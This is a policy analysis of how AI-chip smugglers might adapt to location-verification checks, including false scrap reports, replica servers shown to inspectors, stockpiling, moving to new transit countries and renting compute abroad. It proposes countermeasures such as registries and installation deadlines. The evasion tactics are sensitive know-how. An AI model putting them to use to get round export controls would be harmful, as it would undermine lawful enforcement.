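The US stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In between, according to the Financial Times, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Its median estimate for an average quarter of 2024, including undetected smuggling, is about 40,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme sped up too, with about $510 million of servers going to China in roughly three weeks from late April, a fifth of what the front company bought in two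 years.

The ban probably caused only part of this rise. The Super Micro scheme began diverting B200s in April, so buyers could get a better smuggled chip just as they lost a legal one. But demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted the ban, which suggests the ban contributed to the rise.

Smugglers may not be able to set up new operations this quickly. The Super Micro scheme started around October 2023, according to the indictment that Freifeld describes, so its organizers had about 18 months to prepare before the rush. They expanded an existing channel within weeks, but that is weak evidence of how long it takes to build a new one.

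Smugglers also moved to Blackwell chips quickly, since Epoch AI assumes that these already made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The smugglers were following customer demand, and there was no location check to avoid. Blackwell chips also happen to be the easiest to check.

It is harder to tell whether enforcement makes smugglers change countries. EconoTimes reports that a Los Angeles case involves shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that a group planned to use Thailand. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and the Taiwanese group allegedly used Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong in a single scheme. Because these routes overlap in time, they are better evidence that smugglers keep several routes open than that they abandon one for another. Either way, closing the route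 through one country is unlikely to stop them for long.

Smugglers may also have responded to company checks by recruiting insiders. Taiwanese prosecutors call a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Zhang the "central figure" in the scheme involving 130 B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Insiders can partly defeat any check that the seller controls, but each one is another person who might talk to prosecutors.

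### Disconnected chips and false reports of broken ones

The simplest way to avoid a timed check is never to connect the chip to the checking system. The user in China loses almost nothing by doing this, because the chips can still exchange data with each other inside a data centre. This method works as well for 10,000 chips as for ten.

Instead, the front company has to explain why its chips are not replying. A registry with a deadline for each chip's first reply would expose the company. Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to tie each chip to a particular site. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep such records but, as Rehman points out, would not require it to. BIS may not need the Act for this. CNAS (2025) argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

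A front company could claim that its missing chips had broken and been scrapped. This would cost little but hide few chips. At the replacement rate of about 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a company with 10,000 chips should lose about 45 a year. If it reported 90, it could hide 45 smuggled chips, or fewer than six servers. If every buyer outside the five largest owners did the same with a year's purchases, which total about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, they would hide about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or only 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025.

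Newer chips in a hotter or worse-run building may fail more often, so BIS would need failure rates for each model before treating a high rate as suspicious. A simpler safeguard would be to require owners to hand in broken chips. This would work less well for checking a claim that thousands of chips had been stolen or destroyed in a fire at once, but no company could make such a claim often.

Some owners may also try to defeat the check by tampering with the chip, the messages or the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald propose guarding against this with the registry, more landmark servers near high-risk countries and inspections to follow up odd results. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing a chip by physical features of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

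### Older chips and stockpiles

Buyers who wanted to avoid timed checks could go back to the A100, which can't respond to one securely. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and replacing those would take about 1.5 million A100s. Such buying would probably be noticed well before it reached that scale, because second-hand prices outside China would rise steeply.

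Used H100s are a more serious gap, because a server sold before the rule may never have received the update it needs. The June 2026 version of the Act would cover the server if it were resold, but a seller who ignored the rule might go unnoticed if the registry listed only new chips. CNAS's proposal to report every change of ownership would help, because BIS could compare the seller's records with the buyer's.

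Smugglers could also buy more chips before the rule takes effect, since the Act gives Commerce up to a year to require the checks. If they doubled their 2025 rate during that year, they would bring in an extra year's supply of 480,000 H100-equivalents. At the prices in the Super Micro case, this would cost about $8.5 billion. Buyers would have to raise that large sum early, but little of it would be wasted because they could use the chips as soon as they reached China. They would mainly lose the chance to wait for newer models.

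A cheaper option would be for a front company to buy chips lawfully in India or Taiwan before the deadline, keep them there, and send them to China later. Chips bought early and not resold would apparently need no security mechanism, so nobody running timed checks would notice when they left.

Commerce can reduce stockpiling by giving less notice. BIS filed its November 2026 rule for public inspection on the 16th and put it into force on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster, the only general allowance for shipments already on their way was conditional and lasted 30 days. Rehman objects to the Act's one-year deadline because AI is advancing so quickly. The risk of stockpiling is a more specific reason for Commerce to act before the deadline.

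Large orders from companies with nowhere to install the chips would also be a warning sign. The Super Micro front company allegedly bought about 80,000 chips, which would need more than 100 megawatts of electricity at full load. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector without a list of serial numbers can still see that a building is too small for the chips its owner claims to keep there.

### Moving to new countries

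A smuggler who leaves Malaysia needs a new company, a freight agent and a plausible customer somewhere else. Registering a company costs very little compared with a server priced at $250,000 or more. Transformer reports that such shell companies disappear once they have re-exported the chips. Smugglers could relocate like this on a fairly large scale, because known cases already involve at least half a dozen transit countries and BIS's new licence requirement covers only five.

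BIS has not explained in detail how it chose those five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule contains no country-by-country evidence. BIS may have good evidence that it can't publish, but outsiders can't judge whether it has considered where smugglers would go next.

Changing countries would help smugglers much less against location checks than against country licences, provided that the checks apply everywhere. A chip that an Indian company has registered in Mumbai would have to respond from near Mumbai. Moving from Malaysia to India would help smugglers again if Commerce required timed checks in Malaysia but accepted a yearly certificate in India, which the June version would allow. Commerce would then have to tighten the requirement in new places as quickly as smugglers reached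 them.

Trade data could help find those places. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's clue is that China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China. It would be easy to repeat this comparison for other countries each quarter. But it would miss chips that smugglers declared as something else on arrival, and the figures come out after the servers have moved. The trackers that US authorities have hidden in some shipments can follow chips in transit, when timed checks don't work, but authorities use them only for shipments that already look suspicious.

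Smuggling routes may also begin inside the United States, where the Act would not require location checks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. These deals may have been lawful, and they don't establish that any chip went to China. But BIS should find out who owns an American buyer before taking reassurance from its address.

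### The replica servers

The use of replica servers in the Super Micro case is the most elaborate known attempt to deceive inspectors. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants set out thousands of these "dummy" servers where the front company was supposed to be storing the real ones.

Super Micro's compliance team audited the front company in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. The Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. On the evening of 18 December, the day before the inspection, a surveillance camera filmed Willy Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies, which they then packed in Super Micro boxes. Sun allegedly made false statements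 to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct justice. The charges against Wally Liaw and Steven Chang remain allegations. Super Micro said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

Replicas probably cost little compared with the servers whose absence they conceal. Nobody has published the cost of these replicas, but at a hypothetical $5,000 each, 2,107 would cost about $10.5 million. The same number of real servers would cost around $530 million at the prices in the case. The method evidently works for thousands of machines as long as inspectors only count boxes and read labels, but switching on a few machines at random would have exposed it.

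Remote timed checks alone might not have exposed the scheme so quickly. The front company claimed the servers were in storage, which is also an innocent reason for a chip not to reply. A company could have told BIS the same story for months. That possible delay is the best practical argument for setting a strict installation deadline and sending an inspector to power on the servers if a company misses it.

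### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company that can't get smuggled chips may rent the same chip models abroad. At recent black-market prices, renting looks like the cheapest response, because a customer of a Malaysian data centre pays close to ordinary rent. It also scales well, since by ChinaTalk's median estimate Chinese companies already had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s.

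Location checks would not expose a front company that kept its servers in Johor and secretly rented them to the customer it used to supply in Shenzhen. Since the November 2026 rule, large rentals of this kind generally need a licence. BIS would need customer and payment records to find unlicensed ones. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer, and rate the audits' likely effectiveness as medium.

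If Chinese companies switch to renting chips instead of buying smuggled ones, the checks have still partly succeeded. The chips remain in a country where the US can ask for an investigation, and the operator can cut off the tenant. Unlike smuggling, renting is also legal if the tenant has a licence or uses too little computing power to need one. But it doesn't much reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies, which the chip controls were meant to limit.

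### Deterrence, detection and denial

Location verification could work in three ways, which people often confuse. Deterrence means someone decides not to smuggle because he expects to get caught. Detection after the fact means BIS learns that a chip was smuggled, and perhaps who sent it, while the chip keeps running in China. Denial means the buyer in China can't use the chip.

Timed checks mainly detect violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that verification in general cannot physically prevent a violation, so it needs to be backed by a threat, such as an end to further sales. That threat does little to deter a user who already has the chips and does not expect to buy from an authorized seller, but it does more to deter a company in Malaysia that might resell its chips and wants to keep buying them.

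In the Super Micro case, prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, about ten months after the $510 million group of servers went to China in April and May 2025. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, when the chips will have run for more than two years if they work normally. But according to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the charges became public. Stopping the next shipment probably matters more than the date of the trial.

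The speed of that scheme is a problem even for a good system. If a front company could keep moving $170 million of servers a week, a three-month deadline for the first reply would let it move about $2.2 billion before anyone declared a chip missing. BIS could limit the damage by making each new shipment depend on replies from the last one, so a new customer would have to install one batch before receiving another. Honest cloud companies would dislike the delay, so BIS might want to drop the condition once a buyer had a good record.

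The main conspiracy charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison, which should deter an executive in California more than a broker living in a country that won't extradite him. Feldgoise told Tavenner that no enforcement system could stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to find and disrupt large rings.

Simple location checks don't stop a smuggled chip from working, so the case for them has to rest on deterrence and detection. Denying smugglers the use of their chips would require a different feature. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid digital permit to keep working. AI Frontiers describes geofencing, which would disable or slow a chip outside its authorized area, and says a secure version might need more extensive changes to the chips. Either feature would make a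 smuggled chip much less valuable, but it would also give foreign customers a real reason to complain about kill switches, and a fault could shut down legitimate data centres.

### Whether large buyers would absorb the costs

Supporters of location checks often say that a check doesn't have to be perfect. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it is useful as long as it makes evasion more expensive. Sceptics can answer that the organizations behind most smuggling have plenty of money and would pay the extra cost.

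On money alone, the sceptics currently have the stronger argument. A smuggler who buys a B300 server for $550,000 and sells it for $3.4 million makes nearly $3 million before expenses. If location checks added $500,000 to his costs, the trade would still be very profitable. The highest asking prices may not reflect real sales, but even selling at twice the purchase price would leave some profit.

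But a large scheme needs companies that Nvidia or a server builder will trust with very large orders, and people willing to put their names to them, and both are hard to buy. Without location checks, a front company can last for years. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025, which would take about seven front companies as busy as the one in the Super Micro case. If checks shut down each front after six months, smugglers would need 14 new ones every year. With cloud fronts of the size that Grunewald and Aird imagined in 2023, smugglers would need about 44 if they all stayed open, but almost 90 new ones a year if each lasted six months.

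Each new company would have to place enormous orders soon after it opened, which is a warning sign. Splitting the orders among hundreds of small shell companies would draw less attention to each one, but it would require more directors, bank accounts and freight agents, any of which could lead investigators to the rest. Smugglers with state backing could perhaps manage this for a while, but they seem unlikely to be able to do it every year at the 2025 volume without more of their people getting caught.

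An imperfect check probably does help, mostly by shortening the life of front companies rather than by making chips more expensive. The benefit depends on BIS or the seller acting within months. If a failed check leads only to prolonged correspondence, the front company may last as long as it would have without the check.

### Adding adaptation to the coverage formula

The earlier formula for the share of smuggled computing power that checks expose assumed that smugglers behaved as before. A fourth term allows for those who change their methods:

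share exposed after adaptation = share exposed before × (1 − share of exposed smuggling that escapes)

With the starting values, the checks exposed 41% of smuggling. If 30% of that smuggling escapes, the share exposed falls to 0.41 × 0.7, or about 29%. The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody has watched smugglers respond to a working system. The table shows how the result changes for three of the earlier scenarios.

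| Share of exposed smuggling that escapes | Starting values | Quick and thorough follow-up | Hopper chips and most buyers enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 52% | 61% |
| 10% | 37% | 47% | 55% |
| 30% | 29% | 37% | 43% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 70% | 12% | 16% | 18% |

Better enrolment could make up for a lot of adaptation. If Hopper chips and most buyers were enrolled, the checks would still expose 43% after losing 30% to adaptation, slightly more than under the starting values with no adaptation.

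The new term should cover only changes that the other terms leave out. The second term already counts chips that smugglers never enrol, and the third allows for failed checks that nobody follows up. Renting abroad should be counted with the other ways smugglers' customers replace computing power. The new term would then cover extra stockpiling, moves to places with weaker checks, a switch to older chip models, and new ways of deceiving inspectors or explaining missing chips.

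Of these, false scrap reports could hide only small quantities, and A100s would soon become scarce. Stockpiles and false claims that chips are in storage could hide far more, and both rely on chips that nobody has switched on where they are supposed to be. To keep the escape rate low, BIS should start by setting a short deadline for each chip's first reply and holding back the buyer's next shipment until that reply arrives.
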